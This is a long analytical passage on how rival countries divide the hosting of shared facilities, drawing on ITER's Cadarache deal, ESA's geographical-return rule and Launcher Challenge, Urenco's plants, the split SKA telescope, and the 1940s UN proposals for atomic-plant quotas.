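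### Why settle the terms before the roles?

Setting terms for the host and non-host before either is named can work like dividing a cake between two children, where one cuts and the other chooses. The child who cuts has a reason to cut evenly, because it may end up with either piece.

Suppose hosting is worth 100 to Europe and 80 to Japan, and the host must pay the non-host an amount *t*. Europe proposes the payment and Japan then chooses its role. If Europe sets *t* at 50, it ends up with 50 whichever role it gets. Japan would have 30 as host and 50 as non-host, so it chooses to let Europe host, and both are content with their roles.

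With any payment between 40 and 50, only one side wants to host. Both want to host if the payment is below 40, and neither does if it is above 50. A well-chosen payment can therefore end the contest without a vote, provided one side values hosting more than the other.

The method restrains the parties only while they are unsure of their roles. Let *p* be the chance that a party will host, and *v* the value of hosting to it. Its expected gain is

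$$p(v-t)+(1-p)t = pv+(1-2p)t$$

At even odds, the last term is zero, so on average the party gains nothing by arguing for a higher or lower payment. If Europe has a 90% chance of hosting, each extra €1 million in the payment costs it an expected €0.8 million and gives Japan an expected gain of the same amount. The two are then negotiating the price of Japan's withdrawal, whatever the payment is called in the document.

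### Did the parties already expect Cadarache to win?

The site had not been officially chosen when the parties agreed on the terms. The French research minister, François d'Aubert, announced that the deal could lead Japan to decide not to host. Toichi Sakata, a senior official in the Japanese science ministry, replied that Japan had never made proposals suggesting it would concede, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting* (2005).

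Most of the other evidence suggests that both sides expected Cadarache to be chosen. On 18 April, six days after the ministers agreed to speed up the talks, EU research ministers restated the need to start building on the European site by the end of the year, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *ITER* (2005). Just after the Geneva meeting, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan, EU reach basic agreement over ITER* (2005) reported that the Japanese government was preparing to give up Rokkasho. By the end of May, Japan reportedly wanted ITER money to upgrade an existing fusion centre at home in return for withdrawing its bid (AFP, *Japan sets concessions to give breakthrough reactor project to EU*, 2005).

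The price supports the same conclusion, because it barely changed when the names were removed from the terms. Under the final terms, Europe's €339 million for the Broader Approach equals about 7.4% of the construction estimate. Adding this to Europe's 50% share gives 57.4%. The same calculation for Japan, starting from 10%, gives 17.4%. In the autumn of 2004, when the offer openly assumed that Japan would lose, the figures were 58% and 18%.

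The blank labels probably also helped by letting Japan negotiate its compensation without publicly conceding. The government feared that if it abandoned the bid openly, the prefecture around Rokkasho might refuse to store spent nuclear fuel, according to a Japanese newspaper report carried by AFP in June. ITER is therefore good evidence that neutral wording can save face, but it only weakly supports the idea that parties agree on fair terms when they don't know who will host. To test that idea, the parties would have to sign the terms first and then choose the host by a vote or by drawing lots.

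The stakes were also lower than for a strategic facility. The main nuclear powers had declassified their fusion research by 1958, and Åberg notes that fusion research offered a way to cooperate without short-term risks. If France hosted, Japan stood to lose prestige, contracts and expertise. Europe could replace some of each, but a threat to Japan's security would have been harder to compensate for.

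### The host premium after India joined

When India became the seventh party in December 2005, Europe's share of the construction cost became 5/11, about 45.5%, and every other party's became 1/11, about 9.1%. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the parties could also unanimously agree to add a reserve of 10% of the original estimate, shared in the same way. With the full reserve, Europe would pay 50% of the original estimate and each of the others 10%. These were the same maximum shares as before India joined, so its contribution in effect funded the reserve.

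The host premium is largest during construction, when Europe's share is 50%. For operation and decommissioning, Europe's share falls to 34%, while Japan and the United States pay 13% each and the other four members pay 10% each. The Community budget could cover no more than 40% of the construction cost, so the rest of Europe's share had to come from other sources, chiefly France. France therefore pays a premium within Europe, much as the host of JET did, in addition to the premium Europe pays relative to the other members.

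Sweden agreed to pay about 35% of the construction cost of the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Lund, and Denmark, which hosts its data centre, agreed to pay about 12.5%. Together they pay nearly as large a share as Europe does at ITER. But Europe is a large economy that would have paid a substantial part of the cost of any fusion project. Sweden has only about ten million people, so most of its 35% is a premium for hosting the facility.

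Promising to pay a percentage of the cost is also risky for the host. Europe agreed to pay a fixed share of whatever ITER would cost, while the €339 million for projects in Japan was fixed at its May 2005 value, so every later increase in construction costs has made hosting more expensive relative to that part of the side payment.

### What Japan received

Europe kept its promise to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General. ITER's first two Directors-General, Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima, were Japanese. Bernard Bigot, from France, took over in 2015, and Pietro Barabaschi, from Italy, followed in 2022. The Joint Paper did not specify how many terms the non-host's candidates should serve.

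The voting rules also limit the host. During construction, Europe has three votes and each of the other six parties has one. A decision needs six votes, so Europe needs the support of at least three other parties, and the other six can outvote it if they all agree. Some decisions require unanimity, and any decision about complying with French regulations needs Europe's consent. During operation, Europe has six of the 20 votes, and a decision needs 11 votes from at least four members.

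Although Japan lost the contest for ITER, the Broader Approach gave Rokkasho a research centre with a supercomputer, facilities for running experiments remotely and a prototype accelerator for materials testing. In Naka, Europe and Japan built JT-60SA, a large tokamak, though smaller than ITER, designed to support it. JT-60SA produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in October 2023, while ITER was still under construction.

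The promise about DEMO has been worth less so far because it applies only if the parties build the demonstration plant together, which they have not agreed to do. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Commission set out a plan in December 2026 to help companies build the EU's own first commercial fusion plants. A concession that depends on a future joint project loses its value if the partners build separately.

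### The cost of building ITER in pieces

The extra orders for Japan were easy to accommodate because ITER's members contribute mainly in kind, supplying components and services instead of cash. Åberg estimates that these contributions cover 85% to 90% of the project's funding. The 2006 agreement divided the components into about 90 packages and allocated them among the members. Each member has its own agency, which orders its packages from industry.

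The parties had chosen this system long before they argued over Cadarache. Around 1990 a working group compared it with central purchasing, which the Europeans had used for JET and considered more efficient. Other parties wanted less money to cross their borders, and all of them wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor. The group proposed as a compromise that a central team integrate the design and each party deliver its own packages. It also proposed an artificial currency, the ITER unit of account, to value each package without regard to exchange rates or local wages. The Joint Paper expresses Japan's extra 10% in these units.

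The system let the members divide the work precisely, but it compromised the engineering. Europe and South Korea both make parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma and is the first safety barrier. Russia and China both make the same kind of magnetic coil. Akko Maas, an ITER manager, told Åberg that any safety expert would want a single manufacturer for the vessel. The central organisation is also weak, because the members control the contracts. Around 2010 European scientists complained that it could coordinate the contributors but had no authority over them, according to Physics Today's *ITER collaboration defuses standoff*, though another participant scoffed at the idea that it had no power. Iotti, then chair of the ITER Council, listed "someone in charge" among the conditions for success in *ITER–Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* (2015).

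ITER has been late and expensive. In 2005 its backers expected to finish construction by 2015, as Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize* reported. By 2018 EU auditors put the delay at 15 years and said construction costs had risen 82% since 2010, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018). A new schedule in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034. In October 2025 the auditors warned that Europe's contribution had risen by another €4.2 billion, to €25.8 billion. In 2004 the Commission had expected to pay at most €2.3 billion for construction, although the two figures use different prices and may not cover the same items.

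These totals do not show how much of the increase comes from dividing up the work. ITER is the first machine of its kind, inflation and supply problems have also raised its cost, and no centrally purchased version exists for comparison. The site deal can explain only a small part of the cost, since it moved a tenth of the orders from Europe to Japan within an existing system.

Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of the vessel's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They added the seventh in November and expect to install the last two by mid-2027, as Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported.

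In-kind contributions protect the host's rivals in a way that a cheaper system would not, because the host cannot finish the machine until its partners deliver the last components. That protection weakens once the facility works, unless the host still depends on the others for spare parts or expertise. In-kind work also lets each member show its taxpayers what they got for their money. The European Space Agency pursues the same aim with geographical return, but it collects the money first and places the contracts itself.

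## Guaranteeing each member a share of the work: the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) builds satellites, rockets and space probes for 23 member states. Under its rule of geographical return, or *juste retour*, each member's industry receives contracts in proportion to that member's contribution. Because ESA signs the contracts, it has leverage over its suppliers that ITER's central organisation lacks. According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, the agency's predecessors also applied a principle of "fair return".

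### ELDO's rocket in national stages

One of those organisations was the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which tried to build a rocket called Europa in the 1960s. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and Germany the third. The British stage, adapted from a cancelled missile, usually worked. But every attempt to put a satellite into orbit failed, the last in November 1971.

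In *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), the historian Stephen Johnson blames the way ELDO managed the work more than the division of the work itself. He argues that each government ran its own stage and that ELDO's secretariat had too little authority to fix faults where one country's equipment connected to another's.

Later projects fit that explanation. ELDO's sister organisation for research satellites also spread its contracts among members, and most of its satellites worked. European states shared out the work again for the Ariane rocket, but this time France paid most of the cost and its space agency managed the whole project. The first Ariane launch, in December 1979, succeeded. Ariane's engineers could also learn from Europa's failures, so better management may not fully explain the rocket's success.

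### How to calculate a member's return

Annex V of ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), the amended text of a treaty signed in 1975, sets out the rule, and the calculation starts with what each member pays. Every member must help fund the science programme, basic research and general running costs, in proportion to the size of its economy. According to ESA, these mandatory activities make up about 20% of members' payments. The rest goes to optional programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation, and each government decides how much to give each one. It can opt out of a programme at the start, or leave later if costs overrun by more than 20%. Money from outside bodies such as the European Union follows separate agreements.

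ESA then adds up the contracts that each member's companies have won. The Council, where the member states vote, gives contracts different weights according to their technological interest. If satellite instruments had a weight of 1 and construction work 0.5, a country that won €10 million of each would get credit for €15 million. The weights make it harder for ESA to satisfy a member with routine work alone. ESA also has to report separately on how it distributes advanced research contracts.

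Companies can have offices in several countries, so ESA needs a way to decide a company's nationality. ESA considers where the company has its registered office, management and research centres, and where it will do the work. It also audits companies, and looks most closely at subsidiaries and at firms in countries that are short of contracts.

A member's return coefficient is its share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. If member *i* wins contracts with a weighted value of $w_i$ out of a total $W$, and pays $c_i$ out of a total $C$, its coefficient is

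$$r_i=\frac{w_i/W}{c_i/C}$$

A coefficient of 1 means that a state's share of the weighted contracts equals its share of the contributions. Suppose a state pays €200 million out of €2 billion, or 10%, and its companies win €170 million out of €1.8 billion in weighted contracts, or 9.4%. Its coefficient is 0.94. An equal share would have been €180 million, so the state is €10 million short.

The coefficient does not measure how much of its payment a state recovers. If every contract in this example has a weight of 1, ESA has spent the other €200 million on its own staff and sites, and the state has recovered only 85% of its payment. Applied to ITER, the same formula gives Japan a coefficient of 2, because Japan has the right to supply 20% of the components while paying 10% of the cost.

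Members' coefficients must average 1 when weighted by what each member pays:

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{C}\,r_i=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}=1$$

One member's return can therefore exceed 1 only if another's falls below it. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the return at 0.9 to 0.95 for all members over five years. By this arithmetic, that range can be a guaranteed minimum but not every member's actual return.

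### The minimum and how ESA enforces it

The Convention lets the Council choose the minimum coefficient but forbids it to go below 0.8. The Council has at times set a much stricter minimum, such as 0.96 in 1996. The lawyer Andreas Lenz, in *Times of change for European space institutions*, put the working target in late 2024 at around 0.93. The state in the example would pass at 0.93, which requires €167.4 million in contracts, but would have failed at 0.96, which requires €172.8 million.

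ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and keeps a running total. The Council reviews them formally every five years, with an interim review before the end of the third year. If the trend suggests that a member will fall below the minimum, the Director General must propose a remedy to the Council, and the remedy takes precedence over ESA's normal rules for awarding contracts. The process was slower under the original treaty. JAXA's *Annex V* shows that ESA first had a year after a failed review to correct the shortfall within the normal rules.

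ESA can correct a shortfall by inviting bids only from companies in certain countries. Britain's recent recovery from a shortfall also involved helping bidders. In 2022 British organisations received 93p in contracts for every £1 Britain paid, after ESA's overheads, according to the UK Space Agency's *Record UK contract wins through European Space Agency*. The UK agency partly blamed the effort of applying and small companies' unfamiliarity with ESA. It set up a task force with ESA to find more contracts and ran 21 training courses. From June 2022 to December 2024, British organisations won £844 million in contracts, 15% more than the expected £732 million, and the return rose to 99p.

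Members with a surplus may also have to pay. At the end of 1996 Sweden and Switzerland were below the limit, with a combined shortfall of 33 million ECU, the unit that preceded the euro. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) required every member with a surplus above 10 million ECU to help make up this shortfall in proportion to its surplus. The ministers also decided to restart the statistics in 2000, so that old imbalances would not restrict new contracts.

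### What the rule costs and what it brings in

In a September 2024 report on the European economy, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for ESA to abandon geographical return. He argued that the rule fragments European industry by spreading contracts across too many firms. In December 2024, Josef Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, responded by calling it "a very fundamental rule" that members strongly supported.

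Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two in *Building a European competitive edge in space*. They credit the rule with holding ESA together politically and raising a lot of money, but think it now limits competition and should gradually give way to selection on merit. They also report that ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA, and that Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023.

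Neither figure measures the effect of geographical return. Slow paperwork can have many causes, and the market share fell during the years when the American company SpaceX made launches much cheaper. The rule also applied long before 2008, when Europe's share was twice as large.

Critics also point to Ariane 6, which first flew in 2024, four years late. De Selding (2023) reports in *ESA relaxes prove-it-first requirement for small launchers* that ESA denied the rule was to blame. Lenz cites Ariane 6 as a prominent case in which ESA used an exemption from the rule, so it is a poor test of what the rule does when fully applied.

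Some critics of the rule have an interest in changing it. Lenz notes that they include established main contractors, which bear much of the extra cost of working with small and inexperienced partners. Without the rule, these contractors could keep more work for themselves or choose cheaper suppliers. France, the largest space power in Europe, also regularly criticises the rule, as de Selding noted in *ESA*, an article on the December 2024 review.

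Smaller members have more to lose. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* warns that faster procurement has to be balanced against the investments of "emerging" members, although Eurospace represents industry as a whole. Latvia, an associate member, defends its payments partly by citing the economic return. According to Latvia Space, ESA projects have added €13.4 million to the country's economy since 2020.

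Whether the rule is worth keeping depends on how much members would pay without it. If spreading the work means that each euro buys 10% less, the rule must raise contributions by about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) for ESA to do as much as it could without the rule. Nobody has measured the loss or the increase well enough to show whether the rule is worth keeping, but governments' choices give some idea of what they are willing to pay for.

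In November 2025 ministers met in Bremen to decide on contributions for the next three years. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each state promised to each optional programme. Only Spain contributed to one component of a new Earth observation initiative, promising €325 million. ESA asked for €100 million for the first phase of another part of the initiative, and governments offered €167 million. Poland offered €55 million of this, more than three times as much as Germany.

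Spain would have had less reason to send €325 million through ESA if companies elsewhere could have won most of the work. But a component that only one state pays for is close to a national project, so the guarantee may increase ESA's budget more than it increases cooperation among members. Even with the guarantee, governments covered only 79% of the €3.77 billion that ESA wanted for space exploration.

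Members promised a record €22.3 billion at Bremen, 17% more than in 2022 after inflation. The rule applied in both years, so it cannot easily explain the rise. Worries about security and Europe's dependence on other countries probably matter more.

### Competition first, contributions afterwards

ESA is now testing a way to keep each country's contracts in proportion to its payments while letting companies choose their own partners. Under "fair contribution", according to Payload's *ESA launches its launcher challenge*, ESA holds a competition, picks the best proposals and then asks governments to pay according to how well their companies did.

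Suppose two states each plan to put €100 million into a €200 million project. Under the usual rule, ESA has to find about €100 million of work for each state's companies, even if one state's companies are much better. Under fair contribution, the better companies might win €140 million of work and the others €60 million, and each government would pay what its own companies won. Both coefficients would be 1. But the government with the better companies would have to find another €40 million, and if it refused, the project would be short of money.

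Ministers had approved a more cautious version in 1997. It guaranteed a state's companies at least 80% of the work that its original promise would have earned them, and capped the state's final payment at 120% of that promise. In the example, the most uneven split allowed would be €120 million and €80 million. These rules limit unexpected costs for finance ministries, but also how much work can go to the better companies.

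The current trial is the European Launcher Challenge, which supports companies developing small rockets. In July 2025 ESA shortlisted Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg from Germany, PLD Space from Spain, MaiaSpace from France and Orbex from Britain. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled* gave a target of €169 million for each company. ESA then asked the companies' home governments whether they would pay.

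Governments promised €902 million at Bremen, according to European Spaceflight's *Updated* (2025). Of the €784 million they assigned to particular companies, about 93% went to companies in their own countries. Spain assigned all of its €169 million to PLD Space, and France assigned all of its €179 million to MaiaSpace.

The contracts followed the money. ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) announced the first three in August 2026, when a contract with MaiaSpace was nearly complete:

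| Company | Promised in November 2025 | Contract in August 2026 | Main payer | Other payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | €205.7m | €197.8m | Germany | Norway, Austria |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg | €190.5m | €186.9m | Germany | Britain |
| PLD Space | €169.1m | €158.9m | Spain | Germany |

Both German companies received more than the €169 million target, and PLD Space received less. ESA judged whether each company was good enough, but the size of each contract depended heavily on how much the company's own government would pay. The competition therefore did little to move money across borders towards the best rocket. The EU's AI gigafactories also depend on matching payments from the governments that support them.

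Britain backed the programme but lacked a successful company. It promised €144 million and left €112 million unassigned. Orbex, its only shortlisted company, has since collapsed. ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo* described the money as still unassigned in 2026. Fair contribution is supposed to avoid such problems by fixing payments after the competition, but governments made their promises when ESA had only a shortlist.

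Outside the Launcher Challenge, the old rule still appears to be in force. In December 2024, a review team of officials and industry representatives proposed simpler accounting and larger, more flexible programmes, and members were due to vote on a revised policy at Bremen. ESA (2025) did not mention a revised policy when it announced the results. In March 2026, Des Dorides and colleagues still described the move towards merit as under consideration. They suggested testing fair contribution, letting states transfer money between related programmes, or balancing returns across a field instead of within each programme. ESA (2026) also did not list geographical return among the main outcomes of its October Council meeting. Ministers will next meet in Rome on 15 December 2026, mainly to discuss space exploration.

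### Shared work and a single launch site

Geographical return makes it easier to accept a facility in another country, because the companies that build it need not be near it. The Convention also lets members use ESA-owned inventions free of charge, so non-hosts can gain skills as well as income. However, a state may withhold information it obtained outside ESA if sharing it would harm its own security, and rivals would probably use that exception often.

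The rule does not decide where ESA puts its own establishments. The Convention places the headquarters in the Paris area, and members have spread the other main sites among themselves:

| Establishment | Location | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and test centre | Noordwijk | Netherlands |
| Mission control | Darmstadt | Germany |
| Astronaut centre | Cologne | Germany |
| Earth observation centre | Frascati | Italy |
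| Space science centre | Near Madrid | Spain |
| Telecommunications centre | Harwell | Britain |

The locations of these sites do not closely match members' contributions. Germany pays 23% of the latest budget, and France and Italy 16% each, according to Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget*. Yet the largest establishment is in the Netherlands, which pays far less than any of the three. The return coefficient counts contracts, so it leaves out the salaries that ESA's own staff earn and spend near a site. A host can therefore gain more than a non-host with the same coefficient.

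More governments now want to host an ESA site. At Bremen, ESA signed letters of intent with Norway to study opening a centre in Tromsø and with Poland to study opening one for security and dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Poland was also the largest contributor to the first phase of the security-related Earth observation programme. Its contribution and the proposed centre may be part of the same bargain, but neither ESA nor Poland has said so.

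ESA's large rockets, Ariane 6 and Vega C, launch from French Guiana, a French territory on the coast of South America. France chose the site in 1964 because it was about to lose its launch base in Algeria. The site is near the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket extra speed, and has open sea to the east. The French space agency runs the base, and French police and soldiers guard it.

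The Convention makes ESA the owner of facilities acquired for its optional programmes, and only the Council can transfer them. But ownership does not give ESA control of the roads, the port or the police. In March 2017, protesters demanding better public services in French Guiana blocked an Ariane 5 on its way to the launch pad, and launches did not resume until May. France had not intended to stop the launches, but every member that needed the rocket had to wait for the dispute to end.

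Guaranteed work can compensate a non-host for lost income, but it does not remove the danger of a rival controlling the site. In the earlier example of a joint plant hosted by A, a security loss of 30 would leave B at minus 12 even if contracts gave B all of the host's extra 10.

As at ITER, non-hosts have some leverage over the host as long as it needs new supplies from them. Every Ariane 6 needs a new upper stage, which ArianeGroup assembles in Bremen, and new boosters with casings made in Italy. If France seized the launch site, it could use the rockets already there but would struggle to replace them. A laboratory or computing centre, by contrast, can run for years on equipment partners have already delivered.

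The Launcher Challenge may also reduce members' dependence on French Guiana. Isar Aerospace launches from Andøya in Norway, and Rocket Factory Augsburg plans to launch from the Shetland Islands in Britain. Both companies are German, but the countries hosting their launch sites promised them money, €25 million from Norway for Isar and €10 million from Britain for Rocket Factory Augsburg. The current versions of their rockets are designed to carry at most a tonne, while Ariane 6 can lift more than 20 tonnes into low orbit. ESA therefore still has only one launch site of its own for its heaviest satellites, the one in French Guiana.

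## Dividing capacity among several countries

Members can avoid choosing a single host if they can divide the facility. The uranium company Urenco runs similar plants in several countries. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, has one part in South Africa and a different part in Australia. In the late 1940s, diplomats at the United Nations discussed a treaty that would fix each nation's share of the world's atomic plants, but never agreed on one.

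### Urenco: similar plants in several countries

Most nuclear reactors need uranium with a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Raising that proportion is called enrichment, and a gas centrifuge does it by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links thousands of them together. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, if the operators enrich it much further, for a bomb.

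By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were all developing centrifuges. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, their ministers agreed in March 1969 to set up a joint company, and each country was to build its own pilot plant. The three governments signed a treaty a year later in the Dutch town of Almelo. It gives each government, or a company it nominates, the right to an equal stake (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971).

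Britain, Germany and the Netherlands owned Urenco equally, but at first only Britain and the Netherlands hosted its enrichment plants. Britain's pilot plant was at Capenhurst, in north-west England, and the German and Dutch pilot plants stood side by side at Almelo, in the Netherlands. Germany did not host a plant until 1985, when one opened at Gronau, just across the Dutch border.

A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises Urenco and takes all its decisions unanimously. Each government can therefore block:

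- the site of any new major installation
- exports of equipment or enriched uranium to other countries
- transfers of centrifuge technology to other countries
- changes to the ownership of the joint company

A veto does less damage at Urenco than it did at ITER because Urenco's existing plants keep running while governments argue about the next one. ITER had no reactor while its members disagreed about the site.

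The Treaty of Almelo also stops a member from using the partnership's skills to compete with it. No member government may support commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme on centrifuges must first offer the work to the joint company, which has four months to accept.

In return, each country has a claim on the output. Urenco must do its best to meet orders from customers in all three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. If Urenco and the other governments will not pay for all of the expansion, the customer's country can require the company to proceed by paying the rest. It cannot require the new plant to be built on its own territory, because the site still needs unanimous approval. This guarantee made it easier for Germany to wait for a plant of its own.

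In 1978, the export veto allowed the Dutch parliament to hold up Urenco's plan to enrich uranium for reactors that Germany was selling to Brazil. Parliament wanted stricter control over the plutonium the reactors would produce. The dispute gave Germany a reason to want enrichment on its own soil, although a German plant would not have removed the Dutch veto.

The treaty is less clear about what happens if the partnership ends. Since July 1981 any member has been able to leave with a year's notice. The three governments must then negotiate the consequences, but no article settles who keeps the plants. Each government would start those negotiations with a working plant on its territory. The rules on secrecy and peaceful use stay in force until the governments replace them.

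Urenco has since expanded beyond its three founding countries and now enriches uranium in four. In 1992 the three governments signed a separate agreement with the United States, still in force according to a later treaty, to allow a plant there. It opened at Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010. In the early 2020s Almelo was the largest site, with a capacity of roughly 5 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Capenhurst and Eunice each had between 4 and 5 million, and Gronau had a little under 4 million. The total is about 50 times the founding treaty's initial target of 350,000 units.

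No country hosts much more than 30% of this capacity. The United States hosts about a quarter but owns none of the company. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and German utilities own the rest. If the United States seized the plant there, the owners would still have three plants.

Having several hosts could make it harder to shrink the business. *Urenco 1970‒2020*, published in 2020 by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, described a company under pressure from market overcapacity and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. The treaty sets out how to approve a new site but has no specific rule for choosing one to close. Demand recovered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western utilities looked for other suppliers, so the owners have not had to make that choice.

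### The Square Kilometre Array: a different telescope for each host

A radio telescope can combine signals from many antennas so that they work like one large instrument. Astronomers planned the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) to have a total collecting area of about a square kilometre. It needed a remote place with little radio interference. By 2012 the choice was between southern Africa and a joint bid from Australia and New Zealand. South Africa and Australia had each begun building a smaller telescope on its proposed site.

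An independent site advisory committee found both sites suitable but preferred southern Africa. In May 2012 a majority of the SKA's members nevertheless decided to use both. South Africa would get most of the dishes in the first phase, and Australia would get the rest, along with all of the low-frequency antennas.

Dividing the SKA in this way did little harm to the science, because the dishes and the low-frequency antennas observe different radio frequencies and would have been separate instruments even on the same site. Splitting a single set of dishes between two continents would have been a much bigger compromise, since the distances between dishes determine what the telescope can see.

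The members had to pay for separate roads, power supplies, data links and maintenance staff at each desert site, and for separate computing centres in Cape Town and Perth to process the data. Some of this work was already under way for the two smaller telescopes, which reduced the extra cost of using both sites.

In 2015 the SKA's board had to fit the first phase into a budget of €650 million. It cut the number of new dishes in South Africa from 190 to 133, halved the number of low-frequency antennas from a planned 262,000, and postponed the extra dishes in Australia. A telescope on one site might also have needed cuts, so these cuts do not show how much capacity was lost by using two sites. They left each host with one complete telescope, which made the division simpler.

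The split gave South Africa less than the advisory committee had recommended, and Australia more. But unlike Japan at ITER, neither country had to accept compensation for losing, and each could tell its voters that it had won a telescope.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded in 1957, also divided its research by function. Its Joint Research Centre had four sites by the early 1960s. Ispra in Italy worked on reactors, Karlsruhe in Germany on plutonium and similar elements, Geel in Belgium on nuclear measurements, and Petten in the Netherlands on testing materials in a reactor. France, which had the largest nuclear programme of the six members, hosted none of them and concentrated on its own laboratories. Ispra's main project, a new type of power reactor, ended in the late 1960s without leading to a commercial plant. A site can easily stay open after its original work ends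 if the host government defends it. All four sites are still open, and Ispra now works largely on subjects other than nuclear energy.

Rivals would have to decide how much the facility's parts should depend on each other. If Australia withdrew from the SKA, South Africa could keep observing with its own dishes, so neither host can stop the other's work. But in a strategic facility, that independence would give each host something useful to seize. Parts that only worked together would be less tempting to seize, but either host could then shut down the whole project by closing its own site.

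### Quotas for atomic plants, 1946 to 1949

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission spent two years on a plan to put dangerous atomic plants under international ownership. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had left the division of plants among nations to be negotiated, so the Commission faced the problem of strategic balance.

The Commission's second report, in September 1947, proposed that the treaty itself set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no location had a larger share than the others (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). An international agency would own and run the plants on behalf of all the members, and would agree with each host on where in the country to put them. Because the distribution among countries affected world security, the Commission did not want the agency to decide it.

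Fixing the shares in a treaty was a sensible precaution. If a majority of the agency's members could move plants from one country to another, they could change the military balance by a vote. But shares fixed by treaty are hard to adjust when technology or the demand for energy changes.

#### Plants, ore and fuel need separate quotas

A quota on plants limits how fast a country could make bomb material after seizing them, but not how much material is already there. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) therefore has entries for quotas on ores and nuclear fuels as well as the location of dangerous plants.

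A simple calculation shows how plants and stockpiles interact. Suppose a state needs an amount $M$ of bomb material for a useful arsenal, has a stockpile $S$ on its soil, and hosts plants that can make $q$ a year. If $S$ is less than $M$, the time it needs after a seizure is

$$T=\frac{M-S}{q}$$

If $M$ is 500 kilograms and $q$ is 200 kilograms a year, the state needs two years with a stockpile of 100 kilograms, but only six months with a stockpile of 400 kilograms and the same plants. Two countries with equal plants can therefore be far from a strategic balance. Ore matters too, because a seized plant can run only as long as the host has uranium to feed it.

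The answer also depends on whether the treaty counts nations or alliances. If five powers each hosted 20% of the plants and four of them were allies, the fifth would face an alliance hosting 80%. If each side hosted half instead, the fifth power would have 50% and each ally 12.5%, and the allies might well object. The distinction mattered to the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the United Nations.

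#### Why the Soviet Union objected

Soviet delegates mainly attacked international ownership. According to Wu, their representative, Andrei Gromyko, called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and argued that it would let the agency interfere in a country's internal affairs. The United Nations Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) also records his charge that the plan would create an international atomic trust under American control. In Paris later that year, another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, said that inspectors would in effect give American commanders a map of military targets in the Soviet Union.

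The two sides also disagreed about the order of events. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and existing bombs destroyed within three months of the ban taking effect. The United States, the only country with such bombs, wanted a working system of control before it gave them up.

Quotas were one of the few ideas that seemed to interest both sides. In the summer of 1947 Gromyko expressed tentative interest in dividing atomic activities among countries by quota, according to the sociologist Edward Shils in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*. The majority did not follow this up. In August it adopted a Canadian resolution that dismissed the Soviet control proposals as inadequate. When Gromyko answered British questions on 5 September, he did not include quotas among his control measures, though he returned to the idea later.

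Shils wrote in 1948 that the majority should have taken the opportunity, even though it would probably have come to nothing. They had little to lose by exploring it. But the two sides may not have meant the same thing by a quota. The majority wanted an international agency to own the plants and a treaty to say how many each country would host. Vyshinsky proposed quotas for raw materials and atomic fuel as a way to avoid international ownership, which would have left the plants in national hands.

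Quotas on nationally owned fuel would have depended on strong inspection, since a country could exceed its quota by hiding material. The Soviet Union offered only periodic inspections, normally of plants that governments had declared. So the disagreement about inspection would have returned even if everyone had accepted quotas in principle.

By May 1948, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission had reached an impasse and could not prepare a draft treaty, according to its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948). The United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948) records that in October the Swedish delegate Rickard Sandler listed the location of plants and the distribution of quotas among the important problems still unsolved.

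In August 1949, six governments tried again to agree on international control of atomic energy. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) includes a British list of essential points for a treaty. One was quotas for "production and other dangerous facilities", but the list gave no figures. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, wanted to discuss the prohibition of weapons first, and the others agreed. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb that August, and the talks stopped in November.

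Even agreed quotas would have been hard to put into effect. The existing American plants gave the United States far more than an equal share, so the agency would have had to close some of them or build similar ones in the Soviet Union. The United States would have lost its lead if plants were closed, and building them in the Soviet Union would have taught Soviet engineers how to run them. Urenco's three founders avoided this problem because they were all already developing centrifuges and none had a large plant to give up.

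### How much scale does division lose?
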